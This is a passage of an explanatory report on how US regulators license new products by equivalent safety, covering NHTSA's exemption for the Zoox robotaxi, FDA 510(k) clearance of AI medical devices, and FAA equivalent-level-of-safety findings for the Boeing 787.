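# Equivalent-Safety Standards and the Licensing of New AI Systems

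## What it means to license a product by equivalent safety

Safety regulators usually admit a new product by checking it against written requirements. When a product cannot meet a requirement because the requirement assumes an older design, some regulators let the maker show instead that the product is at least as safe as something they already accept. Such a rule is an equivalence standard, and the thing already accepted is the baseline. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies such a rule when it clears medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when it certifies aircraft designs, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when it exempts unconventional vehicles from its standards. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes the same kind of comparison for AI models.

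### A car without a brake pedal

Zoox, a US robotaxi company, builds a passenger car with no brake pedal. An automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, operates the car, so its occupants don't need one. But the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which new US vehicles must meet, require a pedal. The brake rule, which the government publishes online in the eCFR as *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, states that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". It also requires the car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres on a dry, nearly level track in at least one of six attempts, both when fully loaded and when almost empty.

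The robotaxi can meet the 70-metre limit, but it has no pedal, so it cannot meet the pedal requirement however good its brakes are. Its maker therefore has to argue that the pedal was only a means of stopping the car, and that the robotaxi stops as well as a car with a pedal.

Even that modest claim takes some work to test. The existing rule measures stopping distance from the moment force reaches the brake control, and the test driver presses the pedal with between 65 and 500 newtons. A car without a pedal has no such force to measure, so engineers must pick an electronic command to stand in for a hard press. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist, reported in Automotive Testing Technology International that the industry has no agreed signal for a human "panic stop", and that NHTSA's proposed revision of the rule leaves the choice to each manufacturer. He described a similar gap in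 the test of hot brakes, in which one of two consecutive stops must be 89 metres or less. An automated controller detects fading brakes and raises the pressure to compensate. The proposal does not specify whether engineers should leave that function on during the test, though this could change the car's result.

### The four parts of an equivalence claim

Every claim of equivalent safety, including the one in the pedal case, has a baseline, a comparison, a margin and conditions on the approval.

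The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) states the legal test for Zoox as an overall safety level at least equal to that of vehicles that comply with every applicable standard. The trade outlet Carrier Management (2026) described the same petition as a claim of safety equivalent to human-driven vehicles, which is a different baseline. A laboratory can test a compliant vehicle's brakes and airbags, but the safety record of human-driven vehicles also depends on drivers, who may be tired or drunk. A new system could match one baseline and fall short of the other. The baseline can be ambiguous even within a single test. Suppose the legal limit for stopping distance is 70 metres, ordinary new cars stop in 45, and the robotaxi stops in 60. The robotaxi meets the legal limit but needs a third more road to stop than ordinary new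 cars do.

The comparison consists of the property the applicant measures and the evidence for it, and it can be narrow or broad. When an aircraft design does not literally meet one airworthiness rule, the applicant may offer compensating factors, which are design features or limits that replace the missing requirement. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) sets out this approach, which keeps the comparison focused on the rule at issue. Zoox's claim is about the whole car, so a strength in one respect may compensate for a weakness in another. To judge that trade, somebody first has to put rear visibility, braking and crash protection on a common scale.

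The margin is how much worse than the baseline a new system may be and still count as equivalent. Let N be the new system's rate of harm, B the baseline's rate and m the margin. The claim is then

N ≤ B + m.

"At least equal" means that m is zero, which data cannot establish exactly. In an invented example, the baseline is 4 injuries per million miles, and a new system records 8 injuries in its first 2 million miles. The measured rates are identical, but with so few events, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the new system's true rate runs from about 1.7 to 7.9 injuries per million miles, so it might be nearly twice as dangerous as the baseline. A regulator who demands high confidence that m is zero will in practice admit only systems that are clearly safer than the baseline, while one who accepts matching averages will sometimes admit a worse system. None of the three US statutes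 sets a number for m, so the choice is left to the agency's judgement.

Conditions limit an approval to the circumstances in which the evidence holds. NHTSA may attach whatever terms it considers appropriate to an exemption, and some can last for the vehicle's useful life. NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption with effect from 31 July 2026. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists among the terms for Zoox a ban on operating in adverse weather and a duty to report regularly on events such as lane departures. The weather ban narrows the safety claim to what the company can support, and the reports provide evidence that nobody had at approval. Conditions can also compensate for a weak comparison, so anyone judging a claim should ask how much of the case would hold without them.

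### Compliance, absolute standards and waivers

Equivalence is easiest to confuse with three neighbouring ideas.

Prescriptive compliance is the ordinary route. Govinfo's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars anyone from selling a new vehicle in the United States unless it meets the standards in force, with a few exceptions. To check the requirement that the brakes have a foot control, an inspector needs only the text and the car. How safely the car stops doesn't affect the result. Compliance is therefore easy to verify and hard to dispute, but an inspector cannot credit a design that achieves the same end by other means.

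An absolute standard sets a level of safety or risk without reference to any existing product. The 70-metre limit is an absolute standard for a single property. Aviation's limit on engine shutdowns, for two-engine airliners on routes far from a diversion airport, comes closer to measuring risk in service. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires the holder of the design approval to issue service information to airlines to keep the worldwide rate of in-flight engine shutdowns at or below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours (one in 50,000) for routes up to 180 minutes from such an airport. For most longer routes, the limit is half that. These limits apply regardless of how other aircraft perform. To set them, the FAA needed an event it could count, a fleet that flies enough hours to measure how often the event happens, and a view on what rate is tolerable.

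A waiver releases the applicant from a rule for some reason other than equal safety. The exemption statute on govinfo, the government's publishing site, shows how close the two can lie. NHTSA must always find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the purposes of the law, and it must also find one of four further grounds:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
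- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall.

A company that obtains a hardship exemption has not shown that its product is equally safe. The low-emission ground falls in between, since it allows some loss of safety (a margin larger than zero, in the terms used above) without specifying how much. Only the new-feature and overall-safety grounds are equivalence standards, but all four grounds lead to a document with the same name.

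An approval can also require equivalent safety without its name saying so. In trucking law, *49 USC 31315* (OpenJurist) allows a short-term "waiver" only if it is likely to achieve safety equal to or greater than the level that would exist without the waiver. The finding the regulator has to make is a better guide to the standard than the name of the approval.

### Why regulators use equivalence, and what they assume

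The most obvious reason to license a product by equivalent safety is that old rules block new designs, sometimes making products less safe. NHTSA accepts that a pedal in a fully automated car is a hazard, because a passenger might step on it and interfere with the driving system. Installing one just to comply with the rules would therefore make a robotaxi more dangerous.

The agency could rewrite the rule instead, and it has started to. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced a proposal in June 2026 to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that humans never drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. This was the fifth standard the agency had proposed to adapt in this way, and NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the work is complete. But rulemaking is slow. The law firm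 Sidley points out in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* that the existing brake rule applies until a final one takes effect, and that the exemption route stays open in the meantime. Equivalence covers the years between a new design and a new rule, and regulators can use the individual decisions when they write the rule that replaces them. Similarly, when FAA staff use the same written solution to a certification problem on many projects, the agency takes this as a sign that the policy is mature enough for general guidance.

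Regulators also use equivalence when nobody has agreed on an absolute level of safety. NHTSA has no standard yet for how well an automated system must drive, though it is developing one. To write it, the agency must decide how many crashes of each kind are acceptable. A comparison with vehicles already on the road lets the agency rule on an application without publicly answering that question.

The first assumption behind an equivalence standard is that the baseline is acceptable. If compliant cars protect pedestrians badly, a new car that is equally safe may protect them just as badly, and its approval will still be lawful. The assumption can also weaken over time through baseline drift, a change in the level of safety that "equivalent" refers to.

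The other assumption is that the new product and the baseline have comparable hazards, and the pedal case fits it less well than it first appears to. As Automotive Testing Technology International notes, the revised brake test would show that a car can stop once a command arrives. It would not show that the software sends the command in time. In an ordinary car, the driver decides when to brake, and the brake rule never covered that decision. A robotaxi could match the baseline on every braking test and still hit someone whom an attentive driver would have seen. Unlike a driver's error, a software fault can also affect every car running the same version on the same day, and a brake test against a conventional car would not reveal that hazard. The conditions on the Zoox exemption address it by requiring a means of taking the whole fleet off the road if NHTSA finds an imminent risk.

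### Three licences compared

A licence here means permission from a public authority that a product must have before it can lawfully be sold or used. The authority grants it to a named holder after checking the product against a standard, and can usually suspend or withdraw it. US agencies rarely use the word for products. The FDA issues clearances, the FAA issues type certificates and NHTSA grants exemptions. Under FAA rules, approving a design is separate from approving its production and from finding that a particular aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly. Licensing by equivalence concerns the design. Most new cars in the United States need no licence in this sense because manufacturers certify their own compliance. They need NHTSA's permission in advance only when a vehicle cannot comply.

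| | FDA device clearance | FAA equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding | NHTSA exemption for equal overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, sections 510(k) and 513(i) | 49 U.S.C. 44704, applied through 14 CFR 21.21(b)(1) | 49 U.S.C. 30113, applied through 49 CFR part 555 |
| Baseline | A predicate, meaning a legally marketed device with the same intended use | The level of safety intended by the rule that the design does not literally meet | The overall safety of a vehicle that complies with all applicable FMVSS |
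| Who decides | FDA | FAA | NHTSA, after public comment |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The company that submits the device | The applicant for the design approval | The manufacturer |
| Limits on the approval | Covers the cleared intended use; no fixed end date; major changes need a new clearance | Covers the particular design; the features that justify the finding must stay in place | Up to two years, renewable; at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months; further terms at NHTSA's discretion |

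In all three regimes, the applicant has to make the case for equivalent safety, so missing evidence counts against the applicant. The regimes use similar terms but different baselines. One baseline is a product, another is the intent behind a rule, and the third is a whole class of vehicles. Only NHTSA's approval has both an end date and a cap on the number of vehicles, which limits the harm if the agency is wrong.

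A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one trained model can write software, answer medical questions, or operate other programs over many steps, and that its developer does not know in advance most of what people will do with it. A frontier model therefore has no single basis for comparison with a predecessor, such as a brake's stopping distance or a medical device's intended use. A model also stops being a frontier model when others overtake it, even if it has not changed. A developer who claims that a new frontier model is as safe as an earlier one must choose which uses to compare, and must account for things the new model can probably do that the old one could not.

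## How the FDA clears a medical device as substantially equivalent

The FDA's clearance route is called 510(k) after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires a manufacturer to notify the agency at least 90 days before putting a new device on sale. The manufacturer must then wait for the agency to decide whether the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. Most devices that need review before sale take this route, and *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) put the share at 98 per cent.

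### The first baselines

Congress created the route on 28 May 1976, when it enacted the Medical Device Amendments. Many devices were already on sale without federal review, and Congress let them stay on the market while the FDA set up its programme. It also wanted newer products to compete with them. vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* explains that a manufacturer could therefore sell a new device after filing a notice that it was equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one sold in 1976. At first the manufacturer did not even need the FDA's permission. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, calls the 1976 products "grandfathered". They became the first predicates because they were on sale by a certain date, and they had not had a safety review of their own.

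The same law required the FDA to sort device types into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III is for devices whose safety neither set of controls can reasonably assure. Most of these need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on another product.

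A new device starts in Class III by default. If the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a predicate, it is placed in the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the choice of predicate also determines the special controls and the safety information that the manufacturer must supply.

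### The decision steps

In 1990 Congress wrote the current test into the statute, largely following what FDA reviewers already did. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for staff and manufacturers, lays out the test as a flowchart.

| Decision | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go to 2 | Not equivalent |
| 2 | Do the two devices have the same intended use? | Go to 3 | Not equivalent |
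| 3 | Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Equivalent | Go to 4 |
| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Not equivalent | Go to 5a |
| 5a | Are the methods for testing the differences acceptable? | Go to 5b | Not equivalent |
| 5b | Do the data demonstrate equivalence? | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

Most lawful products in Classes I and II can qualify as predicates under Decision 1, however old they are. A device loses its eligibility if the FDA removes it from the market on its own initiative or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. Devices that need premarket approval, which have the fullest evidence of safety, cannot be predicates unless the FDA later moves their type to a lower class.

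For Decision 2, reviewers work mainly from the proposed labelling. The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which name the disease and the patients. Two devices can have different indications and still share an intended use. For example, a plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone and a plate for fractures at its ends are both meant to hold a broken long bone together. But a new indication becomes a new intended use if it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not raise, or could make a known issue significantly worse.

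The FDA's example of a new intended use is a surgical device cleared for ablating (destroying) heart tissue, which its manufacturer now wants to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The technology is similar, but the FDA treats the intended use as new for two reasons. The surgeon would have to create a long, maze-like pattern of lesions, with a greater risk of damaging the heart, and only a study of patients' outcomes could show that the treatment works. The FDA also looks closely at any change of body part, patient group or setting, such as a move from hospital to home. New intended uses account for only about one in ten refusals.

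Identical devices are rare, so reviews commonly continue past Decision 3. A technological difference counts if it is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or some other feature. At Decision 4, the FDA determines whether the difference raises a significant concern that did not apply to the predicate. The FDA would refuse to clear a laser for dissecting embryos if its maker cited a mechanical tool as the predicate, because the laser produces heat and reviewers of the mechanical tool did not have to consider how heat affects an embryo. At this step the agency checks that the two products have comparable hazards, whereas anyone relying on a brake test for a robotaxi assumes this without checking.

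Even so, the FDA rarely refuses a device at Decision 4, and the outcome depends heavily on how generally reviewers phrase the question. In one of the agency's examples, a knee implant has a new coating, and reviewers ask whether the coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects how the implant is fixed in place. Both questions apply to any coated knee implant, so the new coating raises no different question. If the reviewers had asked about the effects of this coating's particular chemistry, they could have reached the opposite conclusion.

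At Decisions 5a and 5b, reviewers judge the test methods and then the results. The statute allows them to request only the minimum information that would support a finding of equivalence. They start with the device's description and specifications. If those are not enough, they move on to laboratory tests, then animal or biocompatibility studies, and finally clinical data. In 2014 the FDA's main device review office requested clinical data for fewer than 10 per cent of submissions.

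The general guidance sets no margin and leaves the amount of data required to the guidance on each device type. One of its examples is a home blood glucose meter, a type of device with fairly large errors. The applicant measures the new meter's error against an accurate laboratory instrument and compares it with the predicate's error, measured in the same way. The new meter passes if the two perform equivalently, so the acceptable error depends on the predicate.

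### Several predicates and split predicates

A manufacturer may cite more than one predicate, although the FDA prefers a single one. A new dialysis catheter might take the design of its external part from one marketed catheter and the design of its tip from another, which is acceptable because all three devices have the same intended use. Similarly, a manufacturer could cite the two fracture plates to support one plate for both the middle and the ends of the bone.

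The FDA objects to a "split" predicate, where the manufacturer matches its device to one product for intended use and to a second product, which has a different intended use, for technology. The statute requires the device to match the same predicate on both. Otherwise a company could pair a familiar purpose with a familiar technology and get clearance for a combination that no earlier review had covered.

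Suppose a manufacturer seeks clearance for a knee implant with a new coating, and a hip implant with that coating is already on the market. The manufacturer must use another coated knee implant, not the hip implant, to get through Decisions 1 to 4. After that, it may cite the hip implant as a reference device to show that its methods for testing the coating are sound. Reference devices are common in AI submissions. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 155 AI devices cleared in 2024 with identifiable predicates. Fifty cited a reference device, and 29 cited more than one predicate.

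### After a refusal

A company whose data fall short can file a new 510(k) with better data. More data will not help if the device has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety. Such a device stays in Class III, and the company has to choose between premarket approval and De Novo classification.

De Novo classification is for novel devices of low or moderate risk. Congress introduced it in 1997, and since 2012 companies have been able to request it without first being refused clearance. The FDA assesses whether general or special controls can reasonably assure the device's safety and effectiveness. If so, it creates a new device type in Class I or II, and the device can serve as a predicate for others. High-risk devices need premarket approval.

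De Novo matters for the whole system because it provides a new baseline whose safety the FDA has actually examined. The first company bears most of the burden of that examination, and later ones can rely on it. For AI devices authorised up to 2024, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports a median review time of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for a De Novo request and 349 for premarket approval. A company that can plausibly find a predicate therefore has good reason to look for one.

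### Equivalence and safety in *Medtronic v. Lohr*

The best-known criticism of the route comes from a product liability case. Lora Lohr and her husband sued Medtronic over a failed pacemaker, and the company argued that federal law barred their claims. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let the negligent design claim go ahead because a clearance does not impose a specific federal design requirement that state law could interfere with. The Court described the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety" and as providing little protection to the public. It reasoned that if the earlier device is dangerous, an equivalent one may be too.

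Lawyers have disputed that description ever since. Bexis (2017), who blogs on drug and device law, objects that the Court took its reasoning from a law review article sympathetic to plaintiffs, and that the passage does not describe the modern process. vLex also argues that the Court was looking at a temporary arrangement from the programme's early years. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA accepts that the 510(k) test is comparative but maintains that safety underlies every decision. The agency generally relies in part on its earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective.

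The Court's logic still holds because the 510(k) test, like any equivalence standard, depends on an acceptable baseline. Confidence in that baseline now depends on the predicate's history. If the line of devices began with a De Novo grant, the FDA reviewed evidence for the original device itself. If it began with a product from 1976, the assurance comes from the FDA's later classification of the whole device type and from any special controls, which are a weaker basis for trusting a particular product. As late as 2014, the FDA could still clear some high-risk device types from before 1976 through 510(k) because it had not yet required premarket approval for them.

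### An AI device taken through the steps

ArteraAI Breast is a program that estimates the risk that a patient's breast cancer will spread to distant parts of the body within five and ten years. It uses scanned microscope slides of the surgically removed tumour, along with the patient's age, the tumour's size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the program names one predicate, ArteraAI Prostate, from the same company.

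The predicate passes Decision 1 because the FDA (2025) had granted its De Novo request on 31 July 2025. The grant created a Class II type called "software algorithm device analyzing digital images for cancer prognosis". That name does not specify an organ, which helps with Decision 2. Both programs analyse stained tissue slides and tell a physician how likely a cancer is to spread, but one is for men of 55 or older with prostate cancer and the other is for adults with certain early breast cancers. Body part and patient group are both on the FDA's list of changes that deserve particular attention. The agency nevertheless accepted that the two programs have the same intended use when it cleared the device.

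The technology differs too. Unlike the prostate program, the breast program uses tissue removed in surgery instead of needle biopsies, sorts patients into two risk groups instead of three, and relies on a model trained on other patients. The clearance implies that none of these differences raised a different question at Decision 4. As with the knee coating, a general enough question applies to both products, such as whether the score reliably predicts the cancer's spread.

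Artera developed the model and its cut-off score with data from 11,935 patients in six studies, including 997 cases of distant spread. To test whether the program gives consistent results, three US laboratories scanned 50 patient samples on two scanner models on five separate days. Several samples were close to the line between low and high risk, where a small change in the score would move a patient to the other group.

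The two programs' accuracy cannot be compared on the same patients, because one reads breast tissue and the other prostate tissue. An applicant in this position has to show, from its device's own results, that the device works well in the new organ. The predicate still provides the device type, its controls and a precedent for the kind of claim, but unlike the older glucose meter, it does not provide a measured level of performance to match.

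The FDA (2026) received the submission on 19 December 2025 and cleared it on 4 May 2026, 136 days later. The De Novo review of the predicate had taken 248 days.

### How AI devices use the route

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all 1,614 entries up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 per cent) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and about three-quarters of all entries are in radiology. Each new version that needs its own authorisation gets its own entry, so the list covers roughly 1,195 distinct devices.

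Many of the later clearances rely on a few De Novo grants. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that alerts a stroke team when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. By mid-2026, it had issued 85 further clearances to 27 groups of manufacturers in the device category that this grant created. Any weakness in the controls that the FDA wrote in 2018 could therefore affect dozens of products.

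The clinical evidence behind these clearances is often limited. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reviewed the public documents for 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024. Only 5 per cent had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers design the test before collecting the cases. Only 8 per cent had been tested with a human in the loop, although many such products are meant to help physicians make decisions. Public summaries can omit work that a company did, but a physician choosing a product has little other information.

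Many predicates do not use AI. Among the devices cleared in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found 141 distinct main predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's AI list. The list is incomplete, so a few of the 50 may use AI. The predicates were mostly recent, with a median of 2.2 years since their own authorisation.

Innolitics' *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026) gives the broadest count of how different a device and its predicate can be. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with 510(k) submissions, used its own database of AI devices instead of the FDA's list. It could compare body regions for 1,267 clearances, and in at least 85 of them, or about one in 15, the predicate was for a different region. At least 35 devices used a different type of imaging from their predicate, and at least 122 citations were to a predicate under a different FDA regulation. In one case, a program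 that measures ovarian follicles had a predicate that outlines the chambers of the heart.

Other evidence supports the pattern, though not the exact totals. The FDA's summary confirms the step from prostate to breast. Among 24 AI devices for intensive care cleared through 510(k), *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* identified three whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts and types of image. That is one in eight, but the sample is very small. The practice certainly occurs, but the figure of 85 is best treated as one firm's estimate.

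Innolitics also suggests that a device is stopped by making a new kind of claim. In its data, the AI products that founded new categories through De Novo all did so because they made a kind of claim that no cleared device had made before, such as a prognosis, and never because they covered a new organ or used a new type of scanner. If a client's product is too different from any predicate, the consultancy advises clearing an intermediate device first and then citing it as the predicate. One company went from calcium in the coronary arteries to the aortic valve and then to the mitral valve. Each step may be reasonable, but nobody has to compare the last device with the first. The same problem arose with hip implants and surgical mesh.

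Nearly all of this experience is with software that does one defined job. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

### Approving updates in advance

The FDA reviews a device as it exists at the time of submission, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k). This process works better for a device like a catheter than for software that its developer expects to keep improving. In 2019 the agency proposed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers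 without another submission.

ArteraAI Breast has a narrow plan of this kind, which lets the company add other FDA-cleared slide scanners and file formats once it has validated them for the program. The plan does not cover retraining the model, which is locked, meaning it does not learn from new patients. In the clearance letter, the FDA states that the company needs a new 510(k) if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Selling the altered device without one would break the law. Some plans may go further. Innolitics cites a clearance in which the predicate's algorithm was locked but the new device's algorithm could adapt.

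In an ordinary clearance, the FDA sees the test results before the device goes on sale. With a PCCP, it approves the tests and the passing criteria, and the manufacturer later runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. The finding of equivalence therefore covers versions that did not exist when the FDA made it. This works well when the change is small and the test is clear, as with a new scanner. It would be much harder for a change whose effects the manufacturer could not list beforehand.

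According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA recommends that labelling say when a device has an authorised plan, so users know the device may change. Such plans were still uncommon in 2024, when Almarie and colleagues found them in the summaries of 28 of 168 AI devices.

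## How the FAA finds an equivalent level of safety for an aircraft design

An equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding usually covers one rule, or a few related ones, within the approval of an entire aircraft, whereas a 510(k) clearance covers a whole device. The applicant still has to meet the other rules that apply, so the FAA only has to decide what the unmet rule was for and whether the design achieves that purpose another way.

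### The certification basis

Early in a project, the manufacturer and the FAA settle which rules the design must meet, a list called the certification basis. For an airliner, most of the rules come from Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers large "transport category" airplanes.

The list normally contains the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied. An application for a transport category aircraft lasts five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start. A manufacturer that exceeds this limit can apply for an extension, but must meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate. For a modified version of an older aircraft, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, the manufacturer can still follow some older rules under a separate provision on changed products.

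The FAA makes ELOS findings under 14 CFR 21.21(b)(1), which requires it to find that the design meets the applicable airworthiness rules, or that any provisions it does not meet are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". This alternative applies only to airworthiness. The design must comply with the noise, fuel venting, emissions and fuel efficiency rules covered in the same paragraph. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so showing equivalent safety under one rule does not excuse a hazard that no rule covers.

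### From request to memorandum

The procedure is set out in FAA Order 8110.112A, a 2014 order on issue papers that the FAA website lists as active. An issue paper is a document in which FAA staff and an applicant work through a significant certification question. The FAA introduced issue papers because staff had been handling these questions orally and by letter, and many disputes emerged only late in a project.

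The applicant makes the request and supplies all the data the FAA needs for the finding. The paper then goes through four stages:

1. FAA staff define the issue and give the background.
2. The FAA states its position, including what the applicant must do.
3. The applicant states its position.
4. The FAA writes the conclusion, which sets the final requirements.

In a request for an equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding, the applicant can state its position before the FAA does, because the agency has no view on a substitute until someone proposes one.

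The certification office works with the applicant, but a directorate with authority over that class of aircraft must sign the paper at every stage before the applicant receives it. According to the FAA order, this review is mainly meant to compare the paper with similar ones from other projects and to supply current policy. The comparison makes it harder for one manufacturer to get more lenient terms than another, but it also gives past decisions considerable weight. If the FAA and the applicant cannot agree, the FAA can write its own conclusion, and an applicant who does not meet it gets no approval.

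FAA staff draft the ELOS memorandum while they are still reaching their conclusion. It must identify the rule and the design features that depart from it, describe the compensating factors, and explain how those factors provide the safety the rule was meant to ensure. The directorate has to approve the memorandum before the FAA approves the design. The agency then publishes it and lists its number with the certificate. The order has no step for public comment on a finding, whereas NHTSA must invite comment on a vehicle exemption. Because the memorandum must leave out proprietary information, outsiders can read the reasoning but often not the data behind it.

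The memorandum also records what the manufacturer must maintain once the aircraft is in service. The FAA's draft policy statement, *Guidance for Processing Airworthiness Standard Non-compliances*, treats compensating factors as airworthiness standards. Under that policy, a design found to lack one would be out of compliance, just as if it had failed to meet an ordinary rule.

### The flap lever on the Boeing 787

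The FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006) is a short memorandum on one control in the Boeing 787 cockpit. Pilots use the flap lever to extend wing panels that add lift at low speed. The lever sits close to the throttle levers, which control engine thrust, and pulling the wrong one near the ground could be dangerous.

14 CFR 25.777(e) requires the flap control to be on top of the central pedestal, behind the throttles, on or to the right of the centreline, and at least 10 inches behind the landing gear control. The 787's design does not comply because the flap lever is to the right of the throttles, turning on the same axis, rather than behind them.

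The FAA had no guidance explaining the rule, which had hardly changed since an earlier set of regulations, so its staff inferred the purpose from the text. They concluded that the rule is meant to stop crews from using the wrong control by mistake. The memorandum then lists four compensating factors:

- Seven earlier Boeing models, from the 707 to the 777, have the same or a similar layout. They had flown more than 480 million hours and 260 million flights with no reported issues about the position of these levers.
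- The flap lever is completely to the right of all the throttles, which is more sideways separation than the rule requires.
- The two controls move differently. A pilot must lift the flap lever out of a notch before turning it, while the throttles only turn.
- The airspeed displays show speed markers that change with the flap position, in addition to the flap display that another rule requires. A pilot who moves the wrong lever is therefore more likely to notice.

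The FAA's own explanation relies on the first three. It accepts that the sideways separation and the different movements protect against confusion, and it cites the service record as confirmation. The memorandum attributes the claim about the extra display's value to Boeing.

If crews had made no such mistakes in the service record of 260 million flights, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate would be about one in 87 million flights. But that calculation assumes crews report every mistake, and a pilot who grabs the wrong lever and immediately lets go may well not report it. The memorandum also gives no error rate for cockpits that comply with the rule, so it has some evidence about N in the formula N ≤ B + m but none about B. The finding is an engineering judgement that the layout serves the rule's purpose, and nobody measured whether the two layouts are equally safe.

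The FAA's wording of the rule's purpose also helped Boeing. The memorandum's background section describes the rule as standardising cockpit controls to make them convenient and prevent confusion, but the later statement of intent mentions only inadvertent use. Standardisation matters most to pilots who come from another manufacturer's aircraft and expect the flap lever behind the throttles. The FAA's reasoning that pilots trained on other Boeing models already know the layout doesn't cover those pilots.

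### Escape slides and the 10-second exit

An earlier memorandum for the same aircraft, the FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005), has better numbers. It concerns the slides at Type A exits, the largest passenger doors. The regulations once allowed a slide 10 seconds to inflate after it began to deploy. A later amendment cut this to six seconds for most exits, and Boeing asked permission to exceed the new limit.

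The FAA agreed on condition that the door and slide would both be ready within 10 seconds of someone operating the door, which Boeing had to show in repeated certification tests. The regulations already allowed 10 seconds just to open a Type A door. If the slide starts to inflate only once the door is open, an exit that complies with both limits could take 16 seconds. The 787's slide could therefore inflate more slowly than the rule allowed, but the whole exit had to be ready sooner. This is a stronger case than the flap lever because it compares two numbers, and because they measure what matters in an evacuation, the time until people can get out.

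Precedent also influenced the finding. The FAA had already allowed slides slower than six seconds on a 767 version in 1998 and two 777 versions in 2001. Those derivative aircraft reused slides from models that the FAA had approved under the old 10-second limit. The 787 was a new design, but Boeing asked for a similar finding because its slides would resemble the 777's. The FAA extended the concession for existing equipment to a new aircraft, but still required the 10-second test.

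### A rule's purpose as the baseline

In the flap lever memorandum, the standard is the purpose of the rule, whereas the standard for a new medical device is set by a predicate device. The seven older Boeings in the memorandum are only evidence that the layout works. If they had had a poor record, Boeing's case would have been weaker, but the standard would have been the same.

This makes the FAA's baseline less dependent on what is on the market. But somebody has to state the purpose of a rule that other people wrote, perhaps decades earlier. The outcome can depend on how broadly they state it, much as FDA decisions depend on how generally reviewers phrase a question about a new technology. Anyone preparing an ELOS request would benefit from first looking for evidence of the purpose, such as the explanation the agency published with the rule. Anyone judging a request should check whether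 it leaves out part of that purpose.

This approach also works only when an existing rule addresses the hazard. Otherwise, there is no intended level of safety to match, and the FAA has to use a different method.

### Special conditions and exemptions

A special condition is an extra rule that the FAA writes for a particular design when a novel or unusual feature leaves the existing regulations without adequate safety standards. An exemption releases the applicant from a rule that does apply.

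| | ELOS finding | Special condition | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A rule covers the feature, but the design does not literally meet it | The rules lack adequate standards for a novel or unusual feature | A rule applies, and the applicant asks for release from it |
| What the FAA does | Accepts compensating factors in place of the rule | Adds a rule for that design | Lifts the rule, often with conditions |
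| Test | Safety equivalent to what the unmet rule intended | Safety equivalent to what the regulations establish | The public interest, with safety as part of the case |

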